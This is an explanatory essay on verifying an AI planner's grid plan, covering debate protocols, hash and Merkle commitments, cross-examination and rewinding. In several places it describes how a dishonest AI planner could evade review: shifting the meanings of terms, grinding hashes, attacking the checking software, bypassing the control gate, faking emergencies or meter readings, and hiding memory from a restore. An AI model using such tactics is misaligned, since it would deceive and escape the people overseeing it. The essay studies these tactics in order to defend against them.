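An opponent may know that a plan is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. Suppose it simulates the finished grid and finds that a fault on one line would bring down the whole network. Some step must be wrong, but tracing the failure back to that step may take more computing power than either AI has. If the planner challenges the opponent to name the step, the opponent will probably lose, because almost every step it could name is correct.

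Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. One is easy to construct from a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two secret primes. Quick tests show that the number is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors up to its square root into 10,000 ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these 10,000 claims is false, but finding it would mean narrowing down the smaller factor, which nobody knows how to do efficiently for such a number.

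In this example, an honest opponent could win by explaining the quick test. Debates between people about physics questions were harder to settle. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments with a fatal error that their opponents could not locate, and honest arguments could be just as long and complicated.

The judge can't fix this with a simple rule. If the opponent loses whenever it fails to name a bad step, bad plans will pass, but if it can win by insisting that there is a flaw somewhere, it can defeat every good plan. The engineer can still check steps at random, but this works well only if the plan is short or a bad outcome requires many bad steps.

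Prover–estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, changes what the opponent has to do. As Buhl and colleagues describe it, one AI, the prover, supports its answer with smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover can then dispute one of these probabilities, and the debate continues with that claim. If the opponent is the estimator and knows that one of a plan's 10,000 steps is bad but not which one, it can give each step a 99.99% chance of being right. If the planner, as prover, can't locate the flaw either, it can't show which estimate is wrong, so it gains nothing from the flaw.

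The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. A plan in which every step has to be right may not satisfy this assumption. If a plan has about 10,000 independent steps and each has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole plan is right is about 37%. If each step has a 99.999% chance, it is about 90%. The estimator would have to tell 99.99% from 99.999% for steps it can barely assess. A plan with backup relays, which disconnect a line when the first relay fails, would be more stable because one wrong setting would matter less.

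Where stability fails, the protocol gives no answer instead of a false one. Buhl and colleagues point out that this is safe but not very useful if it happens often. Their wider argument also applies mainly where a few mistakes do little harm, such as in AI research in a closed data centre, and it isn't clear that a regional grid meets that condition.

### What each source assumes

| Source of the questions | What the engineer has to assume | What happens otherwise | Chance of checking step 7,312 if it is the only flaw |
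|---|---|---|---|
| Dice or a beacon | Nobody who wants the plan to pass can foresee, control or repeat the draw. | Someone arranges a sample that misses the flaw. | 1% |
| A hash of the plan | The planner doesn't know where the flaws are, or has almost no chance of escaping even after a huge number of attempts. | The planner rewords the plan until the hash picks harmless steps. | 1% if the planner is unaware of the flaw, and practically zero if it knows about it and rewords the plan |
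| A second AI | The second AI can find the flaw and wants to report it. | The flaw stays hidden unless the engineer finds it some other way. | Nearly 100% if the second AI finds and reports the flaw |

If a plan has only a few flaws, a capable opponent has by far the best chance of finding them. But the engineer can't easily tell whether the opponent searched thoroughly or reported everything it found. Questions chosen by rolling dice are much less likely to reveal a rare flaw, but anyone in the room can watch the roll.

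## Can a plan be committed to by hashing it?

Yes, but the company may not need a hash. It can have the planner hand over all 10,000 steps, then store the text where the planner can't reach it, such as on a write-once disc in the engineer's desk. At 3,000 characters a step, the plan takes up only about 30 megabytes. The engineer then reads each chosen step from the disc. The planner can still argue about what the words mean, but even a very capable planner can't change them.

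A hash helps when the reviewer can't keep a full copy. The simulations behind the plan may run to many terabytes. The plan may also be confidential, since a saboteur could use it to learn which lines will be off on which nights, so the company may want an outside reviewer to see only the 100 steps under review. A hash also helps people who don't trust whoever stores the copy. If a district loses power, a regulator may suspect that the company has altered its copy. A regulator that received the hash before the work began can hash the company's copy and compare the result with the original hash.

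### Hashes, salts and trees

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma changes about half the bits. Some texts must share a hash, because there are far more possible texts than the 2^256 possible hashes. A commitment to a plan is binding only because nobody knows a feasible way to find two such texts, a property called collision resistance.

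The planner writes the plan, so it can choose both texts. It could vary the wording of a sound plan and a flawed one, looking for a version of each with the same hash. A blind search would take about 2^128 attempts, far fewer than 2^256, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday. Even at 10^21 hashes a second, the search would take about 11 billion years.

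A hash alone does not hide short texts well. If an outsider knows that a step sets a relay's delay to between 0.01 and 2.00 seconds, they can hash all 200 possible versions of the sentence and see which one matches. To prevent this, the planner adds a salt, a random 32-byte string, to each step before hashing it, and reveals the salt only when it opens that step. Each step needs its own salt, since otherwise opening one step would expose all the others to guessing. The salts also need a fixed length, or the planner could move characters between the salt and the step without changing the hash.

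If the planner made a single hash of the whole plan, the engineer would need the whole plan to check one step. A Merkle tree, invented by Ralph Merkle in the 1970s, avoids this problem. The planner hashes each salted step, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. The root commits the planner to every step. A plan of 10,000 steps needs a tree with 14 levels, because 13 levels have room for only 8,192 steps. Blank entries fill the rest of the tree's 16,384 places.

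To open step 7,312, the planner reveals the step, its salt and 14 other hashes. If the title page is in place 0, step 7,312 is in place 7,312, and the first of the 14 hashes is that of step 7,313. The second covers steps 7,314 and 7,315. Each later hash covers twice as many places as the one before, and the last covers half the tree. The engineer's program hashes the step, combines the result with the 14 hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. The 14 hashes take 14 × 32 = 448 bytes, so those for 100 steps take less than 45 kilobytes.

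At each level, the program puts the new hash on the left or the right. These 14 choices give the step's number in binary, so the planner can't pass off a sound step 2,040 as step 7,312.

### The order of the review

With a Merkle tree, the review runs as follows:

1. The planner sends the company the root, the number of steps and the name of the hash function.
2. The company passes the root to people it doesn't control, such as the regulator and a public timestamping service, and they record when they received it.
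3. The engineer rolls the dice and announces 100 step numbers.
4. The planner opens those steps, along with any others they depend on.
5. A program checks the hashes, which takes a fraction of a second. The engineer then checks the engineering, which takes all the rest of the time.
6. If the engineer approves the plan, the planner delivers the full text, and the company recomputes the root before any work starts.

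The step numbers should come from dice or a beacon. If they were derived from the root, the planner could keep changing the salts until the numbers matched harmless steps.

A planner can commit to an incomplete plan by hashing rubbish in place of some steps. If a dice roll selects one of those steps for checking, the planner can claim that a disk failure destroyed it. The engineer must therefore count any step that the planner can't open as a failed check.

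A timestamp shows that the root existed before the draw, but the planner may have registered other roots. A planner that has registered 200 different plans can wait for the draw and then produce the plan whose chosen steps all look fine. The company should name one register in advance and accept only one root per review.

The root also fixes only the stored characters, which can look different on different days. A spreadsheet can contain a formula that displays one relay setting until March and another afterwards. A step that links to a settings file commits the planner to the link, but the file can still change. It is safer to write the steps in plain text and include the hash of every file they mention.

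### Could the planner break the hash?

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision resistant. Cryptographers trust it because about 25 years of attacks have failed. People made nearly all of those attacks, so the failures are weaker evidence that SHA-256 would resist a planner that is better than people at breaking cryptography.

By July 2026 such a planner existed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview developed with little human help. One was on HAWK, a candidate for a new US digital signature standard, which had survived two years of expert review. Claude found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematics in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. This reduced the expected number of operations needed to break HAWK's smallest version from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions remain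 impractical to break.

The other attack was on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles a message in 10 rounds, and cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has. Claude's attack on a 7-round version is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it still needs far too much data to be practical. Green (2026) cautioned that the two results are very different in quality.

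HAWK and AES are not hash functions, so neither attack would help a planner swap one plan for another. But Anthropic also reported gains of less than tenfold against two hash functions, SHA-1 and Poseidon. It reported none against SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, or against its successor SHA-3. A tenfold gain against SHA-256 would cut the 11-billion-year search to about a billion years. SHA-1 was already unsafe, since researchers published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Poseidon matters more here because a company that wanted cryptographic proofs about its plan might well choose it. It is newer, and designers of proof systems like it because their systems can process it with little computation.

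A cautious company might prepare for an attack on SHA-256 as strong as the one on HAWK, which Anthropic sums up as halving the effective key size. If a planner could halve the exponent for collisions, it would need about 2^64 attempts, roughly the work behind the SHA-1 collision in 2017. The company could guard against this with little overhead. SHA-512 produces hashes twice as long, so halving its exponent would still leave 2^128 attempts, and opening a step would take 896 bytes instead of 448. The company could also record two roots, one using SHA-2 and one using SHA-3. To swap a step, the planner would then need a pair of texts that match under both.

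It is hard to say how long any such margin will last. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to 12 of the full-strength ones in CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 tasks that researchers released in July 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the benchmark's developers, who thought that such attacks might soon match the published state of the art and in places exceed it. A company may also fail to notice if its planner has found an attack. Claude took a week to find the one on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

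An attack that the planner discovers only after the review does much less harm. The root is already on record, so unless the planner prepared a matching pair in advance, it has to find a second text that matches that root. This is far harder than finding any two texts that match each other, and nobody has done it in practice, even for SHA-1.

A planner would more likely attack the program that checks the hashes. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit mistakes in almost all the software the company tested it on, including several major cryptographic libraries. The company could run two independently written checking programs on a computer with no network connection, which would protect the review better than a longer hash.

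### Commitments that rest on elliptic curves

Some cryptographic systems build commitments from elliptic curves, which are equations whose solutions can be combined by a special form of addition. These commitments can be shorter than hash-based ones, and they allow calculations on committed numbers while keeping those numbers hidden. For example, the planner could prove that the costs of all 10,000 steps add up to the agreed budget without revealing any single cost.

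A Pedersen commitment hides the planner's number even from someone with unlimited computing power, but it binds the planner only if a certain calculation is too hard for the planner to do. A small version uses arithmetic modulo 23 in place of a curve, with 2 and 3 as the public numbers. To commit to a number m, the planner picks a random number r and sends the remainder when 2^m × 3^r is divided by 23. For example, if the planner commits to a relay delay of 3 tenths of a second (m = 3) and picks r = 5, then 2^3 × 3^5 = 1,944, and the planner sends the remainder, 12.

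Suppose the planner works out that 3 is a power of 2 in this arithmetic, because 2^8 = 256 leaves the remainder 3. It can then calculate that r = 6 also opens the commitment as a delay of 6 tenths of a second, because 2^6 × 3^6 = 46,656 also leaves the remainder 12. It can claim either delay, depending on which relay the engineer compares it with. Finding the exponent 8 is easy modulo 23, but on a 256-bit curve, the best published methods for the corresponding problem, the discrete logarithm, take about 2^128 operations.

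A KZG commitment binds the planner to a whole list of values at once. It uses pairings, operations that link points on two curves. On the curve that most systems use, the commitment takes 48 bytes and opening one value takes another 48, however long the list is. Whoever sets up the system must choose a secret number and then delete it, because anyone who has it can open a commitment to any value. A planner that could compute discrete logarithms could recover this number from the public settings.

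Both kinds came under suspicion in December 2026. On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks codes and protects government communications, announced jointly with two other federal offices that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the cryptography.

In separate guidance that day, the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to look for certain unapproved algorithms. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the list, which includes pairing-based cryptography and most elliptic curves, but not the larger P-384 and P-521. Valsorda infers that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. Most pairing-based systems, he notes, use curves of about that strength. Steven Bellovin draws a similar conclusion in *The NSA's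 New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), and adds that RSA, an older system based on the difficulty of factoring, seems unaffected.

The list alone is weak evidence. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that its current rules don't approve any of them for these systems anyway. Other hints support Valsorda's inference, though none is conclusive. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026), Mozilla understood that there had been a substantial advance against at least one widely used public-key system, without needing a quantum computer, but had not seen the discovery. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) recounts that Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256, a very common 256-bit curve,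 was broken in the cryptographers' technical sense. But Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses are in "the underlying mathematics" and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which NIST designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name an algorithm or disclose their methods.

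None of these public statements names Pedersen or KZG commitments, describes an attack on them or gives the resources an attack would need. If Valsorda is right, though, both would stop being binding on the curves people normally use, and the engineer needs a binding commitment. Choosing either for a new plan review would be hard to justify when a hash is enough.

The statements don't mention SHA-2 or SHA-3 either. Their absence from the NSA's list means little, because that list concerns the exchange of keys, signatures and certificates. The companies' assurance about the post-quantum standards is more informative, because one of those standards, the signature scheme ML-DSA, starts by hashing the message with a function from the SHA-3 family. Anyone who could find collisions in that function could forge signatures, so if the standard is unaffected, the function is presumably unaffected too.

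NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in its post-quantum standards on 3 December, although Soghoian notes that NIST seems to have been referring only to the results Anthropic had already published. Those results, from 30 November, concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by independent cryptographers, found that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical.

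A review that commits to its plan with a hash may still depend on elliptic curves for its signatures. A timestamping service signs its timestamps, and the engineer may sign the approval. If those signatures use a 256-bit curve that the planner can break, the planner can forge an approval for a different root, or one with an earlier date, without breaking the hash. The company can use ML-DSA signatures instead. It can also print the root, which is 64 characters long, and have two people compare it by eye.

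### Commitments that bind any planner

A hash can't bind a planner with unlimited computing power, because the planner could find two plans with the same hash. Any commitment shorter than the plan has this weakness. There are fewer possible commitments than possible plans, so some plans must share a commitment.

A commitment that binds every planner therefore has to be at least as long as the plan. The full copy on the engineer's disc meets this condition but hides nothing. In 1991 the cryptographer Moni Naor described a commitment that also hides the contents. The reviewer first sends a random string R of 384 bits. The planner picks a secret seed of 128 bits and uses a public generator to stretch it into 384 random-looking bits. To commit to a 0, the planner sends these bits unchanged. To commit to a 1, it first flips every bit where R has a 1. It later opens the commitment by revealing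 the seed.

To open the same message both ways, the planner would need two seeds whose stretched versions differ exactly where R has a 1. There are at most 2^128 × 2^128 = 2^256 pairs of seeds, but 2^384 possible strings R, so the chance that even one suitable pair exists is at most 2^256/2^384, or 2^(−128). This bound relies only on counting, so computing power doesn't help the planner. Hiding still depends on the generator, because a powerful enough reviewer could try every seed. Used directly, the method needs 48 bytes for every bit of the plan, so a 30-megabyte plan becomes about 11.5 gigabytes, though more compact versions exist.

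No commitment can both hide its content perfectly and bind a planner with unlimited computing power. A commitment that reveals nothing is compatible with every possible content, so such a planner can search for an opening that fits whichever content it prefers. The Pedersen commitment, for example, hides perfectly but binds only a planner with limited computing power. A company that wants both properties against a very capable planner can leave the full text with a notary, who gives the engineer only the steps that the dice select. The company then has to trust the notary to be honest and to store the text securely.

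### From the approved plan to the work

The root proves which plan the engineer approved, but not that anyone followed it. The planner, or another AI that carries out the plan, could load a different relay setting on the night, and the approved text would still match its hash.

The company can narrow this gap with a gate, a small program between the planner and the grid's control system. The gate stores the approved root. The planner must submit the corresponding step, its salt and its 14 hashes with every command, and the gate passes the command on only if these produce the stored root and the command matches the step. The planner can't change the gate, and the gate's checks don't require any knowledge of electricity.

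But checking each step separately isn't enough. Suppose one approved step connects a hospital to a second line and a later one switches off the first. If the planner sends them in the wrong order, it cuts off the hospital even though each step was approved. It could also repeat a step or leave one out. The gate therefore has to record which steps are complete, and each step has to list the ones that must come before it.

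For calculations, the company could ask for a cryptographic proof that a particular program, run on particular data, produced a given result. The planner could use such a proof to show that it computed all the relay settings from the approved fault study with the approved software, so the engineer wouldn't have to repeat the calculation. But the proof would still be valid if the fault study described the grid wrongly, or if nobody loaded the settings.

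Someone also has to compare the records with the equipment. After a relay receives its settings, a technician can read them back, hash them and check the result against the hash in the plan. A transformer has no file to hash, so if a crew installs the wrong model but records the right one, the gate will let the next step go ahead. The company needs inspectors or measurements to catch such errors, and their results should not pass through the planner. It also has to make sure that the gate is the only route to the control system, because a forgotten maintenance account would let the planner bypass it.

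### Plans that have to change

A strict gate would soon interfere with the work. Over a long project, storms will postpone some tasks, deliveries will be late, and a crew will open a cabinet and find equipment that isn't on any drawing. If every departure from the text required a new review, as in the rule for conference schedules, and surprises affected 2% of the steps, the company would need up to 200 new reviews. The engineers would probably start approving changes without reading them.

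The planner can instead commit to rules for the events it expects. A step might take a line out of service at 22:00 if the load is below 80% of capacity, and otherwise on the next night that meets the condition. With 20 independent yes-or-no conditions, the engineer can check 20 rules rather than more than a million possible combinations. The engineer can also check limits that apply whatever happens, such as never leaving a hospital on a single line.

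Permitted deviations need the same precision. A relay delay of "0.6 seconds, within 0.02" leaves the planner little freedom, but "0.6 seconds, or as site conditions require" lets it choose any setting. A planner trying to hide a flaw might well put it in an exception, because the main instruction would look correct. Exceptions therefore belong in the tree with the ordinary steps, where the dice can select them.

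Someone must also decide whether a condition holds. If the planner reports the load, it can choose a branch by reporting a figure that meets that branch's condition, and every command will still match the approved plan at the gate. The reading should come from a meter that the planner can't influence.

For changes that no rule covers, the planner can submit an amended plan with a new root. The company can compare the two trees to see which steps changed, and if there are 40, the engineer can check them all. That may still miss a problem, because a change can make an unchanged step wrong. For example, if relay C must wait 0.3 seconds longer than relay B, raising B's delay from 0.6 to 0.8 seconds makes C's existing delay of 0.9 seconds too short. The engineer should therefore also check every step that depends on a changed one. The committed plan has to include those dependencies so that the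 planner can't selectively omit them.

In an emergency, the grid's operators can't wait for this process, so they need a way to override the gate, with a record of what they did and a new commitment before the planned work resumes. The planner should not be able to declare the emergency itself, because it could then escape its plan by raising a false alarm.

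## How can an AI be held to answers that the plan does not contain?

A hash or a locked disc fixes every word of the plan, but the planner can still decide what the words mean after it hears a question. Suppose two steps of the grid plan read like this:

- Step 3,118: Switch off line 11 at 22:00. Line 12 then carries 460 amps, which is within its safe load.
- Step 3,119: Keep line 11 off until 06:00. A line within its safe load can run all night.

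Power lines heat up as they carry current, so they have more than one limit. Line 12 can carry up to 400 amps indefinitely, or 500 amps for half an hour. Step 3,118 is right only if "safe load" means 500 amps, and step 3,119 is right only if it means 400, so no single meaning makes both steps right. Line 12 will overheat long before 06:00.

The planner can say that "safe load" means the half-hour limit if the engineer asks about step 3,118, and the load a line can carry indefinitely if the engineer asks about step 3,119. Both answers fit the committed text, and a random sample of 100 steps includes both steps only about once in 10,000 reviews.

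The company could demand a glossary and commit the planner to that as well. The glossary would define "safe load", but the definition would use other terms that also need defining, such as "normal weather". The plan also leaves out most of the planner's reasons, such as why it chose to switch off line 11 before line 13. Nobody can write down the answer to every possible question in advance, so the engineer needs some way to hold the planner to unwritten answers.

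### Asking an earlier copy what it meant

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 in which people played AI debaters. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

Dishonest debaters often escaped by shifting the meaning of a word. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice if the opponent denied that the displacement increased, and the ice and air together if the opponent denied that the water would spill. Honest debaters could try to explain the switch, but they had only 250 characters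 for an argument, and judges often failed to follow.

Barnes and colleagues' remedy was cross-examination, which works like this:

1. A debater picks something the opponent said earlier and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the opponent answers. The copy is in the state the opponent was in just after making that statement, so it has seen nothing that came later.
3. The debater can put the question to fresh copies several times, perhaps ten, and quote an answer to the judge.

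For the grid plan, the company would save a copy of the planner as soon as the planner handed over the plan. The engineer could then ask that copy how many amps "safe load" means for line 12 in step 3,118. If it says 500, the engineer can reject step 3,119, and if it says 400, the engineer can reject step 3,118. If the engineer asks several duplicates of the copy and some say 400 while others say 500, the engineer has found a contradiction. If ten duplicates each chose between the two figures at random, they would all agree only once in 512 times.

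A dishonest planner therefore has to settle the details of its story before the questions start or risk contradicting itself. It could also refuse to be specific and say that the safe load depends on conditions. Barnes and colleagues reply that a debater needs specific claims to win an argument, and that the opponent can quote an evasive answer against it. They call part of their reasoning "hand-wavy" and accept that a mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still work. A reviewer can guard against evasion more simply by counting a missing figure as a failed check.

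In theory, cross-examination raises the limit of what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose certificates are exponentially long. A dishonest debater could otherwise describe a huge computation whose intermediate states are too long for the judge to read, and stay vague about all of them. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask an early copy of the debater for any single bit of any state, so the debater's answers work like a written record. *Debate is efficient with your time* uses a version of cross-examination for its results, in which one debater performs a computation and the other checks a single step.

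The theory assumes that the honest debater knows how its opponent would answer each question, because both are copies of one model. The honest debater can therefore pick the question that most weakens its opponent's case. An engineer doesn't know how the AI would answer, and will ask what "safe load" means only if the phrase looks suspicious. A second AI that searched the plan for terms with shifting meanings could help the engineer a great deal.

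### Objections from readers

Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues also designed a version for teams of two. One partner leaves the room and later answers the disputed question after seeing the debate only up to the disputed statement. The challenger's partner then compares this answer with the one given in the debate, and the challenger's team wins the whole debate if the partner correctly guesses which answer came from the absent player.

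One reader pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning should challenge at once. A proposed fix was to ask yes-or-no questions and let the challenger win if the two partners answered differently. But the partners could agree to always say yes, so another reader suggested randomly reversing the question for one of them, which would make two yeses contradict each other.

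A harder problem is that honest partners, like copies of an honest planner, may also disagree if the question is obscure enough. Two copies might reasonably differ on whether 401 amps is within the safe load on an unusually cold night. Language models also make careless mistakes. If an honest planner does so in 2% of its answers, the chance of at least one mistake in ten answers is about 18%. An engineer who treated every difference as a lie would reject many good plans. It would be fairer to look at all ten answers and ask whether the difference would change anything in the work.

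Another reader doubted that copies know everything about each other, because two copies given separate puzzles would each think about their own. Someone replied with the suggestion that the debaters share their internal activity as well as their trained weights, and added that this detail was less uncertain than whether the general approach would work at all.

Barnes and colleagues also worried that, in training, a debater has to surprise an opponent that is a copy of itself while agreeing with its own other copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates lose unless they show the same sign, and they thought the game had no stable solution. This should matter less in a plan review, because an honest planner doesn't need to surprise anyone.

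In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI alignment, Barnes said that questioning saved copies had helped make their debate rules seem much more promising. She did not expect to be able to give strong assurance that any set of rules would hold against powerful AI.

### Provers that cannot talk to each other

Complexity theorists studied separated witnesses long before this. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) introduced proofs with two provers, both untrusted and with unlimited computing power. The provers can agree on any strategy beforehand, but they can't communicate once the verifier starts asking questions. With two provers, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof that doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

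The network of four dots and six lines, which has no valid colouring with three colours, shows how separating the provers can replace locked boxes. The verifier picks a line at random and asks prover A for the colours at both ends. It then tosses a coin to choose one end and asks prover B for the colour there. It accepts if A's two colours differ and B's colour matches the one A gave for that end.

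Prover B sees only the number of a dot, so its strategy is a fixed list of four colours. That list gives both ends of at least one line the same colour, and the verifier picks such a line with probability at least 1/6. Prover A has to name two different colours for the line, so A disagrees with B's list at one end or both, and the coin selects an end where they disagree at least half the time. The verifier therefore catches the provers with probability at least 1/12 in each round, without any boxes.

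The verifier catches cheating provers by asking them overlapping questions. If it asked each prover about only one end, A could always say red and B could always say blue.

Two copies of one planner fit this model well. They have the same training and the same notes, so they share any strategy that the planner worked out before the company copied it. If the company runs them on separate machines with no connection, they can't communicate. The theory assumes that the provers will cooperate against the verifier, so it doesn't matter how loyal the copies are to each other. Identical copies can't take different roles, such as "red" and "blue", unless each copy can tell which one it is, though a machine name or a clock might be enough for that.

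The engineer also has to keep each copy from learning the other's question. Suppose the engineer tosses a coin to decide whether one copy must defend step 3,118 or step 3,119, and asks the other copy only for line 12's safe load in amps. If the other copy knows the result of the toss, it can answer 500 for step 3,118 and 400 for step 3,119, and the two copies will always agree. If it doesn't know, it has to give a single figure, which will contradict the defence half the time.

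The copy can work out how the coin fell from the wording of a question. For example, "the safe load, given that the work lasts all night" points to step 3,119. An engineer can also unknowingly pass information along by letting one copy's answer shape the question to the other. It is safest to draw and word both questions before either copy answers.

László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund later proved that interactive proofs with several provers cover exactly the problems in NEXP, the same class that debate reaches with cross-examination. Ordinary interactive proofs with one prover cover only PSPACE.

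### Restoring one planner before each question

A verifier that can erase the prover's memory needs only one prover. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Ziyi Guan, Yael Tauman Kalai, Ron Rothblum and Zoe Xi, October 2026) defines rewindable interactive proofs, in which the verifier can return the prover to an earlier state and continue from there.

Their method starts from a kind of proof in which the prover writes very long messages and the verifier reads only a few entries of each. Normally the prover would have to send the whole message, or commit to it with a hash. With rewinding, it does neither:

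1. The prover computes the long message and keeps it.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for one entry of the message.
4. Before asking for another entry, the verifier restores the saved state.

Each answer can depend only on the saved state and the entry the verifier requests. The answers the prover would give to all possible requests therefore form one fixed text, even if nobody writes it out. So a cheating prover can do no better than if it had handed over the whole text before the first question.

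In the colouring example, the verifier would let the prover choose its colours, save the prover's state, ask about one end of the line, then restore the state and ask about the other end. Both answers come from the same list of colours, so the verifier catches a false claim with probability at least 1/6, the same as with locked boxes and twice as high as with two provers. The advantage of rewinding over two provers grows with the number of questions. For a proof with 100 queries that rejects a false claim two times in three, rewinding keeps that guarantee, while Guan and colleagues' general conversion to two provers guarantees rejection only about once in 150 runs.

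A plan reviewer could use the saved planner as a commitment to answers that the plan does not contain, because it fixes what the planner would answer to any question about the plan, including questions about its reasons. For an ordinary language model without memory between conversations, the procedure can be as simple as resending the conversation with a different question at the end, as long as the company also restores the model's random choices.

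But restoring the planner only makes it answer the same question in the same way. It can still answer yes to both "Is 460 amps within line 12's safe load?" and "Can line 12 carry its safe load all night?", because they are different questions. In the formal protocol, a query is just a position in a text, and the verifier does all the comparing. The engineer should likewise ask for the smallest relevant fact, such as line 12's safe load in amps, and compare that figure with both steps.

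### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is about long computations that consult a black box, such as a database or a person's judgment. It applies only if the computation is robust, meaning its result would stay the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers changed.

The prover computes a record of every answer it attributes to the black box and everything that follows from those answers. It encodes the record so that any two different records differ in many places. The verifier reads a few entries to check that the record is consistent and leads to the claimed result. It then picks some recorded answers at random and asks the real black box the same questions. If the result is false, the record must contain many wrong answers, and the sample will probably include one.

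An honest prover always passes, while a cheating prover passes one run with probability at most 1/3. This bound allows for a 1/12 chance that an invalid record gets through, a 1/12 chance that the verifier recovers the wrong entries, and a 1/6 chance that the sample misses every wrong answer. The verifier can restore the prover to its starting state and rerun the whole test with new random choices. After 26 runs, the chance that a false result passes every time is below one in two trillion.

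The prover's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation. The verifier has to read the description of the computation once, and can then reuse this preparation for any number of inputs. For each input, its work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is. How often it consults the person depends only on the robustness and the acceptable chance of error, not on the length of the computation.

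None of this relies on cryptography, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. A planner that could find collisions in SHA-256 would gain nothing from them. Guan and colleagues think AI makes it more important to avoid relying on cryptography. They cite an October 2026 algorithm that would compute discrete logarithms on elliptic curves in subexponential time, far faster than earlier methods for large enough curves. The algorithm depends on AI-found results that were still under review when they wrote. If those results are correct, they refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems.

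### Two experiments

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their black box was a small image classifier that guesses the digit from a view of only six nonzero pixels. It is right for about 59% of random views. The computation runs the classifier on many different views of one image and reports whether most of the guesses are a given digit.

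The experiment used between 256 and 2^26 (about 67 million) views. The verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, which hardly changed with the size of the computation. The chance of accepting a false result was at most 2^(−40), about one in a trillion. Beyond about seven million views, the verifier also took less time than running the computation directly, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct computation. The experiment looked up the classifier's answers in a table, so this ratio would probably be much smaller with a slower classifier.

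The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but the task was very easy. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier could estimate a majority just as well without a prover, by sampling about 76 views itself. They also selected 50 images for which the majority was clear. The experiment involved no language model, and the reported runs used honest provers, so it provides little evidence about whether a real planner could get around the restore.

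The other experiment compared rewinding with hashing. Flock, a recent proof system, can show that a computer calculated a large batch of hashes correctly. It makes the prover commit to its long messages with Merkle trees. Guan and colleagues removed the trees and rewound the prover before each query instead, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster.

The gain came partly from dropping the trees and no longer having to encode every message in full, and partly from accepting a larger chance of error. Flock's prover can retry in private until the hash produces easy questions, so Flock is designed for 128 bits of security. A prover under rewinding gets only one attempt, in front of the verifier, so Guan and colleagues considered 40 bits enough. That seems reasonable for a company that stops the review after one failed attempt, but not for one that lets the planner keep trying.

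### What a restored planner can still do

Rewinding works only if the company restores everything the planner can use as memory. Guan and colleagues state that a cheating prover breaks soundness if it has storage outside the restored state. A planner with email access could email itself that the engineer has asked about step 3,118. It could also leave a file on a shared drive, or change a database entry that it will read after the restore. It could even infer from a clock that this is probably not the first question.

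The company should therefore run the planner without a network connection, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose whole state can be saved and restored. This may be difficult if the planner needs live data from the grid, but the company could give it a frozen copy, which would also make the answers easier to compare. If the planner runs on a supplier's servers, the company has to rely on the supplier to restore it properly, and the supplier may want the plan to pass. The theorem also ignores the time needed to restore the planner, but restoring a large model means copying a lot of data before every question.

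A consistent answer can still be false. If the planner believes, or has decided to say, that a relay setting assumes a fault current of 8,000 amps, every restored copy may give that figure, so the engineer has to check it against the company's fault study. Answers about reasons are harder to check because there may be no record to compare them with. A planner asked why it chose line 11 can give a sensible explanation that had nothing to do with the choice. Restoring the planner and asking again will only show whether it gives the same explanation.

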